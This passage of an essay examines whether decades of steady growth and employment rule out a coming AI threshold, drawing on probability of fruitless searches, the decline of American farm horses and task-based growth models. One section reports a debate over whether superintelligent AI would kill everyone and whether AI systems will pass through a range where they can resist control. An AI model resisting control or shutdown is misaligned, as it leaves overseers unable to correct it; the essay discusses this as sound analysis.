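Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied the same calculation with a late-night bus. Tourists at a stop know that 60 percent of routes are still running, and that a bus on such a route is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. After 15 minutes without a bus, the chance that one will come has fallen from 60 to 43 percent, while the chance that it will come in the next five minutes has risen from 10 to 14 percent.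 For a starting probability L, n equal periods and i periods without the event, the formulas are:

chance that it will still happen = L(n − i) / (n − iL)

chance that it happens in the next period = L / (n − iL)

People are bad at this. In two surveys covering 163 people, nobody gave the right answers to the bus problem, even though many had just solved an easier version about searching a desk for a letter. A common mistake was to keep one of the two probabilities fixed. One participant said that "the overall probability doesn't change no matter how many drawers are searched". Critics make the same mistake if they place a threshold somewhere in the next 20 years and then don't lower its probability as years pass without it.

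The risk in the next year rises only because this forecast has a final date. If there were no final date and a threshold, if one exists, had a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, five flat years would lower the probability that one exists to 54 percent, and the risk for the following year would fall from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. Falk and colleagues compare this case to a bus company whose buses arrive at random.

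Years in which the cause could not yet have operated do not lower the probability of a threshold effect. If everyone agrees that machines will be too weak to cause one in the first five years, the probability is still 60 percent after those years, all of it spread over the remaining 15 at 4 points a year. A delay between cause and effect also makes flat years weaker evidence. If the effect takes three years to appear in the statistics, five flat years count as two, and the probability falls only to 57 percent.

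The starting year therefore makes a big difference. In a 2012 paper quoted in the online edition of the chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon counted 56 years without human-level AI since the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. If the chance of achieving it had been 10 percent every year, a wait that long would have had a probability of only 0.3 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would have been quite likely. Muehlhauser and Salamon acknowledged that a different starting year would give a different result.

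A threshold lies at a certain level of the cause, so two years of rapid progress can be a better test for one than a century of slow progress. Suppose the cause is the share of all work that machines can do at a competitive price, and the 60 percent chance of a threshold is spread evenly over every level from zero to 100 percent. If that share rises from zero to 10 percent over a century and employment stays flat, the chance of a threshold falls only to 57 percent. If the share then rises from 10 to 40 percent in two years, and employment is still flat after employers have had time to respond, the chance falls to 47 percent.

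Flat data are thus better evidence about when a threshold might come than about whether one exists. In the 20-year example, five quiet years lower the probability of a threshold by only 7 points, but they rule out the first five years as possible dates and move the average expected date, if there is a threshold, from 10 years after the start to 12.5. Critics are right that 150 years of steady growth barely test a threshold that only very capable machines could reach, but the period since such machines began to improve quickly does test it, to the extent that people are using them.

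### Rules that are nearly always right

Defenders of the trend can make a weaker claim. Even if the record cannot rule out a threshold, "nothing much will change" has been an excellent forecasting rule, and someone who follows it will usually forecast better than people who constantly predict upheaval.

Alexander attacked rules of this kind in another essay, *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*. Its characters include a security guard who assumes that every noise is the wind, and a futurist who dismisses every new invention. Both are nearly always right, but a rock with their answer carved on it would be right just as often. In another story, a volcano has a one in a thousand chance of erupting each year. Advisers who always tell the queen that it is safe win promotion over colleagues who study the lava, and after 500 years nobody at court can recognise the signs of an eruption. At those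 odds, the chance of 500 years without an eruption is 61 percent, so the advisers' perfect record was weak evidence of skill.

Alexander also worried about counting the same evidence twice. If five experts all reject a warning because such warnings are usually wrong, a listener who treats their judgements as independent will become much too confident. The same can happen with the growth record, because economists, investors and columnists who cite the 2 percent trend are all citing the same data series.

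In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that such rules are often worth keeping. A guard who believes that noises are almost always the wind will still react when someone shouts "thief", and is better off than one who expects a robber half the time. False alarms are also expensive. In Alexander's story of a port with a hurricane roughly every twenty years, cautious forecasters keep ships in harbour again and again. If a warning means only a 2 percent chance of a hurricane, the ships should probably sail.

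Mowshowitz also doubted that the rules are as accurate as supposed in the essay. It is easy to be right 99.9 percent of the time about perpetual-motion machines, but much harder about new medical treatments or which countries will become dictatorships. A futurist who gives every big change a probability near zero will do badly in a scored contest as soon as one happens.

But Mowshowitz makes an exception for cases where the hurricane could kill everyone, and gives unsafe AGI as an example. This exception concerns what people should do about a threshold, not how likely it is. A 2 percent risk of a disaster that would cost $10 million does not justify spending $1 million to prevent it, but the same risk of a $1 billion disaster justifies it many times over. Higher stakes can make a small probability worth acting on without making it any larger, so critics do not answer doubts about a threshold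 by describing how bad it would be.

### Whether anything could count against a threshold

If flat data, however long they run, can never count against a threshold, the claim that one lies ahead may seem impossible to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), writing for the AI company Mechanize, make this objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The dispute is about the motives of AI systems rather than jobs or growth, but the logic is the same.

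Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory predicting a murderous superintelligence also make predictions about present systems. They do not require anyone to have observed such a superintelligence, but they call a theory without predictions about present systems "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. A plotter would look just as friendly, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence.

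They also doubt that a sharp line will separate "before" from "after". In their view, AI systems will pass through a long middle range in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. Microsoft is already in that range, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. A long middle range would give people time to notice and correct problems. If so, a flat record in that range would be informative, because trouble would show up there first.

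Critics can answer that the objection applies equally to their opponents. If both sides expect the same calm, then calm is not evidence for or against a threshold. This is correct, but it does not make the two claims equally plausible. Anyone can invent a threshold that today's job figures don't count against, such as that employment might collapse when the world's population reaches nine billion. That idea is implausible because nobody has given a reason to believe it. The poisoned cookies are likewise implausible because people very rarely poison their colleagues.

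A quiet labour market is not evidence for a threshold either, because people who expect a threshold and people who expect none both predicted it. Any estimate of a threshold's probability has to rest mainly on a stated mechanism and on other data series that the mechanism would affect.

The insurance office with 100 clerks has a mechanism of this kind, and an observer can test it before any clerk leaves by timing the machine, looking up what clerks earn and reading their contracts. If the machine stopped improving before it matched a clerk's speed, that would refute the forecast without any change in staff numbers. In chess, the computers' ratings provided the same kind of test.

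Economists who use the peso problem have faced this objection too. Bekaert and colleagues admit that "some such explanation can always be constructed" and that the sample it is meant to explain cannot test it. They wanted to explain why American interest rates did not follow a standard theory, in which long-term rates reflect expected short-term rates. Perhaps investors had reasonably feared periods of high inflation that then came less often than expected. To test this, the three economists estimated their model on data from seven countries, assuming that what happened in one developed economy could have happened in another.

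As the explanation would suggest, the theory did better in Britain, which had more bouts of inflation during the period. Missing inflation alone was still a somewhat implausible explanation of the American figures, but it largely fitted them once the model also let the extra return on long-term bonds vary moderately over time. A claim about an event missing from one sample could therefore be tested on others. The equivalent test for AI would look at occupations, firms or countries where machines have already taken over more of the work. It would require a similar assumption, that these resemble the ones where this has not happened yet.

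Forecasters can also make a threshold testable by saying what should happen on the way to it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to do this for Anthropic's forecast. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says the company should ideally have been more precise and predicted some earlier steps. The post then proposes a definition clear enough to settle whether the forecast was right, considers what would have to happen up to 2027 for it to come true, and puts the chance at about 6 percent.

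The objection succeeds against people who keep postponing the threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives 45 percent to a threshold within 20 years, 15 percent to a later one and 40 percent to none. After 20 flat years, the later threshold has a probability of 15 out of 55, or 27 percent. A forecaster who instead gives 60 percent to a threshold in the next 20 years, with no other new evidence, has ignored the evidence from the flat years. Someone who does this every time holds an unfalsifiable view, even if the original forecast was a good one.

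### Four questions about a flat record

These questions help to show when someone is misusing a flat record, whichever side they are on.

1. Did the supposed cause change much during the period? Defenders go wrong when they count the years from 1870 to 2020 as 150 tests of software that can do research. Critics go wrong when they treat years of rapid AI progress and growing use as if they were equally uninformative.
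2. What would the record look like by now if the other side were right? If it would look the same, neither side can use it. If it would look different only for an early threshold, then early thresholds are all that it counts against.
3. What future record would change the speaker's mind? A critic should be able to name a level of machine ability and use at which continued calm would be a serious problem for the theory. A defender should be able to say what early sign would be a problem for the trend.
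4. What reason does the speaker have apart from the record? A defender needs an explanation of what has kept the series steady, and why it would still work when machines can do most of what people do. A critic needs a mechanism and, ideally, some other series that is already moving. Mentioning horses is not enough, since one collapse shows only that such things can happen.

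## What happened to the horse population

American farms had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 24 million in 1910, according to census counts from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The human population grew at almost the same pace, so at both dates there was about one farm horse or mule for every four people. The Victorian Web, a site on nineteenth-century history, puts the 1910 total at 27.5 million, which matches the farm count plus the animals in towns and mines. By then railways crossed the continent and steam engines drove mills, mines and ships, but the horse counts showed no sign of a coming decline.

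### Why steam raised the demand for horses

Railways did put some horses out of work. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, the year the railway between the two cities opened, and by 1833 only one did. But horses were still needed to carry passengers and goods to and from stations. The blog post *horse drawn society* (2008) quotes the historian F. M. L. Thompson's remark that without carriages and carts the railways "would have been like stranded whales". Henry (2025), in a chapter on travel accidents in Victorian fiction, also links the dramatic rise in horse numbers during the railway age to station traffic.

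Trains therefore replaced horses over long distances, but more rail traffic also created more short-distance work for horses. If a train takes over 48 miles of a 50-mile journey, horses haul each load only two miles, so traffic must grow 25-fold to give them as much work as before. Few routes can have grown that much. But cheap transport also helped cities to grow, and cities needed horses for deliveries, cabs and buses. London had 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900.

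The price of horses rose along with their number. In 1872 the London and South Western Railway paid almost £55 for the type of horse that had cost it £44 10s five years earlier, an increase of 23 percent. A larger supply alone would have lowered prices, so demand for horses must have grown.

Steam did little to replace horses in the fields. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (White 2008) describes steam tractors that weighed more than 30,000 pounds without water, sank into all but the driest soils and sometimes exploded. American factories made fewer than 2,000 a year in the 1890s, and farmers added far more pulling power in those years by buying horses than by buying steam tractors.

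### Why the first tractors left horses in work

Companies began selling petrol tractors in 1902. The early models were almost as heavy as steam tractors, but in 1917 Henry Ford introduced the Fordson, a small tractor that soon dominated the market. In 1922 he cut its price from $625 to $395. The Fordson ploughed well, but farmers could not use it to kill weeds between rows of growing plants, which is called cultivating, because its frame was too low and its wheels crushed the crop.

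*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross 2017) cites a 1922 study which found that tractors of this kind could do 77 percent of the field operations in growing grain, but only 38 percent in row crops such as corn. According to the study, a corn farm needed five or six horses in all, and the jobs that the tractor could not do still needed four to six. A farmer who bought a tractor could therefore sell one or two horses at best, and still had to feed the rest all year. In the six states of the Corn Belt, only about 6 percent of farms had a tractor.

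The number of horses on such a farm depended on the hardest job to mechanise, and hardly on the share of jobs a machine could do. A better tractor that handled 60 percent of the work but still could not cultivate would have replaced few more horses, while one that could cultivate might have replaced all of them. This threshold effect comes from the way farm jobs fit together rather than from any jump in engineering.

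International Harvester, Ford's main competitor, crossed the threshold with the Farmall. Its high frame and adjustable wheels let it pass over growing crops, and it could plough and harvest as well. Popular accounts date it to 1924, but that year the company built only 214 prototypes, and commercial production began in 1925. Several other changes widened the range of jobs a tractor could do:

- The power take-off, which International Harvester offered from 1922, is a turning shaft that drives the machine behind the tractor directly from the engine.
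- Rubber tyres, available from 1932, let tractors haul loads along roads and travel between scattered fields. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had them.
- A smaller and cheaper general-purpose tractor, on sale from 1934, suited farms that kept a single horse or mule, many of them in the South.

In *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), Olmstead and Rhode report that general-purpose models made up 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 and 85 percent in 1940. They conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

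The spread of tractors fits this account. Gross found that between 1925 and 1930, tractors spread faster in Midwestern counties that grew more wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. The pattern reversed between 1930 and 1940, once farmers in Iowa and Illinois had a machine that could do their work. These patterns held when Gross controlled for farm size, local prices, credit, dealer networks and New Deal relief.

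### How fast the numbers fell

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a USDA report (Csorba 1959), records a decline from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958. The last two columns of the table show the declines as yearly averages.

| Period | Horses and mules at start | At end | Total fall | Average fall per year | Average number lost per year |
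|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1940 | 25.7 million | 14.5 million | 44% | 2.8% | 560,000 |
| 1940–1950 | 14.5 million | 7.8 million | 46% | 6.0% | 670,000 |
| 1950–1958 | 7.8 million | 3.3 million | 57% | 10.0% | 550,000 |

The number of animals lost each year hardly changed, staying at about 600,000, but the percentage rate of decline more than tripled because the population was shrinking. The decline from 1920 to 1958 is close to a straight line on an ordinary chart, but it bends steadily downward on a ratio scale, like the one Charles Jones used for American incomes. The population took 24 years to fall to half its peak, another nine to fall to a quarter, and about six more to reach an eighth.

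Losses in some years were worse than the averages. Farms lost 979,000 animals in 1946, the largest number in any year from 1940 onwards, and 12.6 percent of the herd in 1951, the largest share. In the terms used for other series, even these losses were not a discontinuity, but the horse population did have a structural break around 1918, when growth that had averaged about 1.2 percent a year since 1900 ended and a lasting decline began.

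The census counted 18.9 million horses and mules on American farms in April 1930 and 7.6 million in April 1950, a fall of 60 percent, or 4.4 percent a year. Csorba's slightly different figures give 59 percent. Andy Jones says in his talk that 90 percent of American horses disappeared over the same period. Town horses cannot account for the gap, because few were left by 1930. Regional differences cannot account for it either, since even Illinois, in the middle of the Corn Belt, lost 78 percent.

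The horse population did fall by almost 90 percent, but over the period from 1918 to 1960. The popular version makes the collapse about twice as fast as it was, so anyone who uses it to judge how much time people would have to respond to AI will underestimate that time. The correction does not affect the claim that a long rise came before the collapse.

Charts that stop in 1960 also leave out a partial recovery. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, puts the low point in the 1950s and considers an industry estimate of 9.2 million horses in 2003 the best available. People keep most of these horses for riding and companionship, which tractors cannot provide. The 2003 total is about a third of the number of horses on farms in 1918.

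### Why the total changed late

The number of farm horses showed no sign of decline in 1920. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) gives 19.8 million in both 1910 and 1920. Over the same decade, the number of horses kept elsewhere, mostly in towns, fell from 3.2 million to 1.7 million. Cars and lorries could already do most of what a town horse did. Olmstead and Rhode put the number of horses and mules off farms at only 380,000 by 1925.

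Including mules makes the farm total look even better. The number of mules rose from 4.2 million to 5.4 million between the two censuses, so horses and mules together grew by 5 percent on farms, while the total number of horses on and off farms fell by 7 percent. An observer could have reported growth or decline from the same census by choosing which animals to count. Town horses were the most exposed group, like the slowest of the ten insurance offices, and their numbers fell first.

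The number of horses also responds slowly because horses live a long time. Suppose a hypothetical herd of 1,000 has 50 animals of each age from newborn to 19. Every horse starts work at three and dies at 20. One year the breeders cut the number of foals from 50 to 25 and keep it there.

| Years since the cut | Foals that year | All horses | Horses aged three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 850 |
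| 1 | 25 | 975 | 850 |
| 3 | 25 | 925 | 850 |
| 5 | 25 | 875 | 800 |
| 10 | 25 | 750 | 675 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 425 |

The number of working horses does not change for three years and is only 6 percent lower after five, even though the herd has been on course to halve since the first year. The number of foals born is a leading indicator because it affects the number of horses only after a long delay.

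The American herd behaved in much the same way. Its total peaked in 1918, but the number of animals aged three or more kept rising until 1923. The average age of a farm horse or mule then climbed from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935, because breeders were not replacing the old ones. Few owners sent their animals to slaughter. In 1940, the number of horses and mules that went to federally inspected slaughterhouses equalled only 6 percent of that year's decline. Olmstead and Rhode think this reluctance slowed the change, and they attribute it partly to owners' affection for their animals.

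### Foals, stallions and prices

Olmstead and Rhode treated horses as an investment. A breeder who raises a colt spends money for three years in the hope of selling a grown horse for more. They divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising one, a ratio similar to Tobin's q, which economists use for factories and machines. When the ratio is below 1, buying a horse is cheaper than breeding one. Using data from 1914 to 1960, they estimate that a lasting 10 percent drop in the ratio reduced the number of colts, relative to the herd, by about 7 to 9 percent within three years.

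The ratio fell sharply in the early 1920s. In 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half as much as in 1915, adjusted for inflation, and foalings had dropped with the price. Breeders had started to leave the business even earlier. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which sire mules) peaked around 1915 and was typically less than a third as high ten years later. In a larger group of states, stallion registrations fell by 16 percent in 1921 and by another 16 percent in 1922, according to USDA.

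Spending on new equipment changed just as early. Horses and mules still supplied 60 percent of the pulling power on American farms in 1930. But from the mid-1920s on, they made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new power that farmers added each year, except in the worst of the Depression. A forecaster tracking purchases would have seen the shift away from animals about fifteen years earlier than one tracking the total power on farms.

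The 1910 and 1920 census counts of foals are not comparable because they were taken at different times of year. The census counted 613,000 foals on farms on 15 April 1910 and 1,198,000 on 1 January 1920. According to USDA records, about a third of a year's foals are born by mid-April. If the 1910 figure covers only that spring's foals, as its small size suggests, the full-year total would have been around 1.9 million, and the number of foals would have fallen by 1920 rather than doubled. This adjustment is too rough to replace the census counts.

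Lower prices also helped to keep horses in work. As farmers bought tractors, horses and hay became cheaper, so horse teams could compete for longer. By 1925 the price of a horse had halved in five years in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, although barely 1 percent of farms there had a tractor. Tractor dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South, to reduce the supply at home. Cheap horses gave Southern farmers less reason to buy tractors. Since the number of animals held up partly because prices fell, the price was a better warning of the decline than the number was.

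### What people at the time expected

Many of these figures were public, and people drew opposite conclusions from them. In the mid-1920s, USDA published articles with titles such as "Shortage of Work Animals in Sight". In its 1931 yearbook, USDA calculated that farmers needed 1 million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts a year to maintain the herd, and that breeders were producing half of that. The arithmetic was right, but a shortage would follow only if farmers still wanted as many horses as before.

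People could have used prices to tell whether demand for horses was falling. If horses were becoming scarce while demand held steady, they should have become more expensive, as they did in England around 1870. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper item of about 1925, reported that the average value of a horse had instead dropped from $97 to $63 in five years, although mares had produced only about half as many foals in 1924 as in 1918. The item noted that smaller numbers had not raised the price, and attributed this to the petrol engine. It still ended by reporting that it was "too early to say that Dobbin's day has passed" and that some authorities expected a horse shortage and higher prices.

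That caution was more reasonable than it looks now. Crop prices had crashed in 1920 and 1921, and poor farmers buy fewer horses with or without tractors. Horse prices and breeding had also dropped in the mid-1890s, and USDA's yearly estimates of the herd fell by 15 percent between 1893 and 1899. But the 1900 census found far more animals than the estimates implied, and the herd grew for almost two more decades, so a prediction in 1899 that the horse was finished would have been wrong. In the 1930s breeding recovered a little, which could have persuaded people that the worst was over.

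The official data were also less clear than later versions. In USDA's January 1925 bulletin, foals made up 6.1 percent of farm horses in 1920, 1923 and 1924. The steep drop in breeding appears in the series that Olmstead and Rhode compiled from later publications.

The best way to distinguish the 1920s from the 1890s was to look at what tractors could do. In 1899 nobody could buy a tractor that would replace a team of horses on an ordinary farm, but by 1925 one was on sale, and anyone could list the few jobs it couldn't do. Falling horse prices and foalings were much stronger evidence that horses were being replaced once such a tractor existed.

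Around 1910, even a careful observer would have found little warning of the decline in the horse figures. The number of horses in towns had risen since 1900. Stallion licences and the area of land growing feed for horses and mules did not peak until about 1915. The leading indicators turned only a few years before the total horse population did, but more than two decades before it had halved.

Other forecasters expected horses and tractors to share the work. International Harvester, which sold tractors, told farmers in a 1915 booklet that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. The magazine *Prairie Farmer* advised its readers that year to keep the horse but "take away the heavy burdens from his shoulder". For decades, this forecast of how the work would be divided was accurate. In 1940, 53 percent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, another 19 percent had both,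 and fewer than 5 percent had only a tractor.

Csorba found that horses still did light jobs in 1956, such as planting and cultivating on small farms. About a third of farms used a horse or mule for at least one day that year, but two-thirds of those used their animals for fewer than ten days. The forecasters had correctly predicted which work horses would still do, but had not considered how many horses it would need.

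### Other engines and other animals

The history of the horse population supports either side of the argument about flat trends, depending on the year in which the record ends. By 1900, horses had become more numerous through seventy years of railways, and steam tractors had not replaced them either. Someone who inferred from this that the next engines would not replace horses would have been wrong. Earlier engines had left horses with work that people needed more and more of, but later engines did not. People in 1900 could not have predicted this change from the number of horses.

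People choose the horse as an example because its population collapsed, so we cannot use it to estimate how often such collapses happen. A fair estimate would also count the workers, animals and tools that were not replaced while a competing machine improved.

Oxen belong in that count too, although writers on AI seldom mention them. American farms had 2.3 million working oxen in 1860 and 1.0 million in 1880, and by 1900 the census no longer listed them separately. Farmers replaced some of them with horses and mules, which were then the newer technology and grew in number over the same period.

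## Economic models in which growth and wages hold steady and then change

Corn Belt farmers who bought a tractor in the early 1920s kept most of their horses because the tractor could not do every job. Economists have a similar general model of production, in which making almost anything takes many tasks and the one that goes worst limits the result. Conversable Economist traces one name for this idea, the O-ring theory, to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle. Charles Jones expects these limiting tasks, or weak links, to slow the effects of AI.

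### Ten tasks

Suppose a product needs n equally important tasks. If Y₁ is the output of task 1, Y₂ the output of task 2 and so on, total output Y is

Y = [(Y₁^r + Y₂^r + … + Yₙ^r) / n]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1) / σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is very large, Y is close to the average of the tasks. When σ is below 1, even unlimited output from nine tasks cannot make up for a shortage in the tenth.

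In an example with ten tasks, ten workers and an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and Y equals 10 divided by the sum of 1/Y₁ through 1/Y₁₀. At first one person does each task, every task has an output of 1, and Y is 1. A machine that takes over a task raises that task's output to 100. With one machine, Y is 10 / (9 + 0.01), or about 1.1.

| Tasks done by machines | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
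|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 9.2 | 52.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

Now suppose machines take over one task every ten years and displaced workers stay idle. Although the pace of automation never changes, output grows by 1.0 percent a year in the first decade, 1.5 percent in the fourth, 6.7 percent in the ninth and 27 percent in the tenth. Someone with only the first forty years of data would see growth rising slowly and could easily mistake it for a stable trend.

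If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, growth picks up sooner. It peaks at almost 10 percent a year in the ninth decade, and the last machine only doubles output. How abrupt the change is depends partly on how easily people can switch jobs.

The pattern also requires an elasticity below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They cite estimates of how easily capital can replace labour, most of them between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the figure for individual tasks should be no higher. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

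Jones and Tonetti use the same production function to ask what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer makes up perhaps a third of GDP. With the same elasticity, automating all of it would raise GDP by only about 19 percent.

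That figure is low partly because the calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all took other jobs and doubled the labour in those jobs, the production function would give a gain of about 48 percent. That is two and a half times the original figure, but still modest for a machine that can do all office work.

### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

To work out how much past growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. No official series records this, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool built on a language model, to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry, such as fitting windscreens in a car plant. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that had existed throughout the period. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task by each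 decade.

By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people were still doing.

In the model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine goes on improving much faster than the worker would have. The insurance office was similar: in year 9, when the machine drew level with the clerks, switching would have saved no money. Jones and Tonetti express this as an equation for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional workers and equipment do not explain:

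productivity growth = improvement in people and other sources + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

For American private business since 1950, the figures are roughly −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, which gives the actual productivity growth rate of 1.2 percent a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth if firms had given machines no new tasks after 1950.

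The equation also gives a possible reason why growth could stay steady while machines took over more tasks. As machines improve, their work becomes cheap and their share of income tends to shrink, but each new task they take over raises that share. The two effects nearly cancelled out for half a century. Capital's share was 35 percent in 1950 and 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000, before it rose to 42 percent in 2023.

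These results depend heavily on the language model's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half its estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation no longer clearly explains most of past growth.

### Why growth speeds up, and how slowly

Jones and Tonetti then add research to the model and simulate the future. Automation raises output, more output pays for more research, and research produces ideas that improve machines and lead to more automation. In every version they run, growth accelerates for at least fifty years, even though it was stable in the past.

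If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, the acceleration is hard to see. In the March 2026 version of the paper, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

Long-run growth in this scenario depends on whether people keep any essential tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people keep 3 percent of tasks for good, growth falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people themselves are assumed to improve. The two paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. This supports critics of the flat-trend argument, because nobody could tell from growth figures in that period whether an explosion or near-stagnation was coming.

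The other scenario assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this means only that growth would become extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it. Growth in this scenario starts at 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, so the American economy is not on this path yet.

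The paper is preliminary, and its numbers have already changed. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the fast scenario rises to 13 percent a year. The March figure was just under 10 percent.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds that bottlenecks are a fairly weak reason to rule out very fast growth, because output can still rise enormously before they limit it. The Jones and Tonetti formula supports this. With an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive machines in 95 percent of tasks would multiply output by 3.6. Spread over thirty years, that would add more than 4 percentage points to annual growth, even if people always did the other 5 percent of tasks. The review puts the chance of explosive growth this century at about one half if AGI arrives.

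Weak links delay benefits more than they delay harm. Jones points out that damage to one link can cause large losses when production needs all of them. Someone could attack the financial system with an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering. A long period of modest economic gains therefore does not rule out a sudden disaster.

### An objection to the pace

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks even the fast scenario is too slow. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He argues that the low elasticity ties output to human labour only while people do the slowest tasks, and he expects that to end soon. He thinks robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade. Other weak links, such as energy, would then limit growth.

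McCluskey believes that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned from one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so any effect on the pace of automation would barely show up in them. McCluskey cites a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which shows AI completing longer and longer tasks.

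McCluskey is right that the data cannot settle the matter, since most of them predate the systems in dispute. But he also assumes that progress on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones, and the post offers much less evidence for that. Jones and Tonetti think people will still be running kindergarten classes, rewiring renovated buildings and helping patients with dementia through the night for at least several decades. Jones also cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. McCluskey expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs economic growth requires. If machines are still far from doing so by then, his forecast will look wrong whatever the growth figures are.

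### Wages before and after the last task

The ten-task economy can also illustrate what happens to wages. In a competitive market, a wage roughly equals what one more worker adds to output. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and can do any of them equally well, the wage is 1.2 times its original level when machines do one task, 3.8 times when they do five, and almost 28 times when they do nine. The last figure is so high because all ten workers are then doing the one task that limits output.

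When a machine takes over the tenth task, output nearly doubles, but the wage drops back to its original level and the workers' share of income falls from about half to 1 percent. For the ninety years before that, wage data would have supported the view that automation is good for workers, and that view would have been correct for the whole period.

In this example, wages return to their starting point because the machines are free and nothing else is scarce. If people and machines compete for land or energy, wages could fall further, and economists disagree about whether they could fall below the cost of living.

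### The horse's best use

Some economists, including Mokyr and his co-authors, reply that comparative advantage will always leave people something useful to do, even if AI is better at everything. This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some tasks after engines arrived, but for most of them that work was worth less than the cost of their upkeep.

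Suppose that in one day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 4 loads, while a tractor can plough 20 acres or haul 40 loads. The tractor is twenty times as good at ploughing but only ten times as good at hauling, so the horse's comparative advantage is in hauling. The tractor could haul the horse's 4 loads in a tenth of a day, so if the farmer can hire a tractor whenever needed, a day of the horse's work is worth a tenth of the tractor's daily hire price. Feed, shelter and care for the horse cost 60 cents a day.

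| Tractor hire per day | Value of the horse's day | Value minus upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2.00 | $1.40 |
| $10 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| $6 | $0.60 | $0.00 |
| $5 | $0.50 | −$0.10 |

Comparative advantage guarantees only that hauling is the horse's best use at every price in the table. Once tractor hire costs less than $6, the farmer loses money by feeding a horse, even if the horse is hauling. Until then, a steady fall in the hire price doesn't change whether the horse is worth keeping.

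A similar ceiling on wages applies to any work that AI can do, because an employer will not pay a person much more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. A person's upkeep includes food, housing and everything else they need, and its cost might fall if AI makes goods cheaper, or rise if data centres compete with households for electricity and land.

### How people differ from horses

Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* (2025) defends the view that people will do better. He was replying to readers, including Zvi Mowshowitz and Matthew Barnett, who agreed that human labour would still be worth something but thought it might be worth less than the cost of staying alive.

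Tabarrok argues that engines could replace horses much more completely than AI can replace people. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one worker of the first kind can replace the same number of the second kind in every job. He thinks engines came close to this because they were about a hundred times better than horses at everything. An AI might instead do the work of a thousand software engineers but only two economists. Even people with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other, so people and AI probably are too. More AI should then raise the amount each person can produce.

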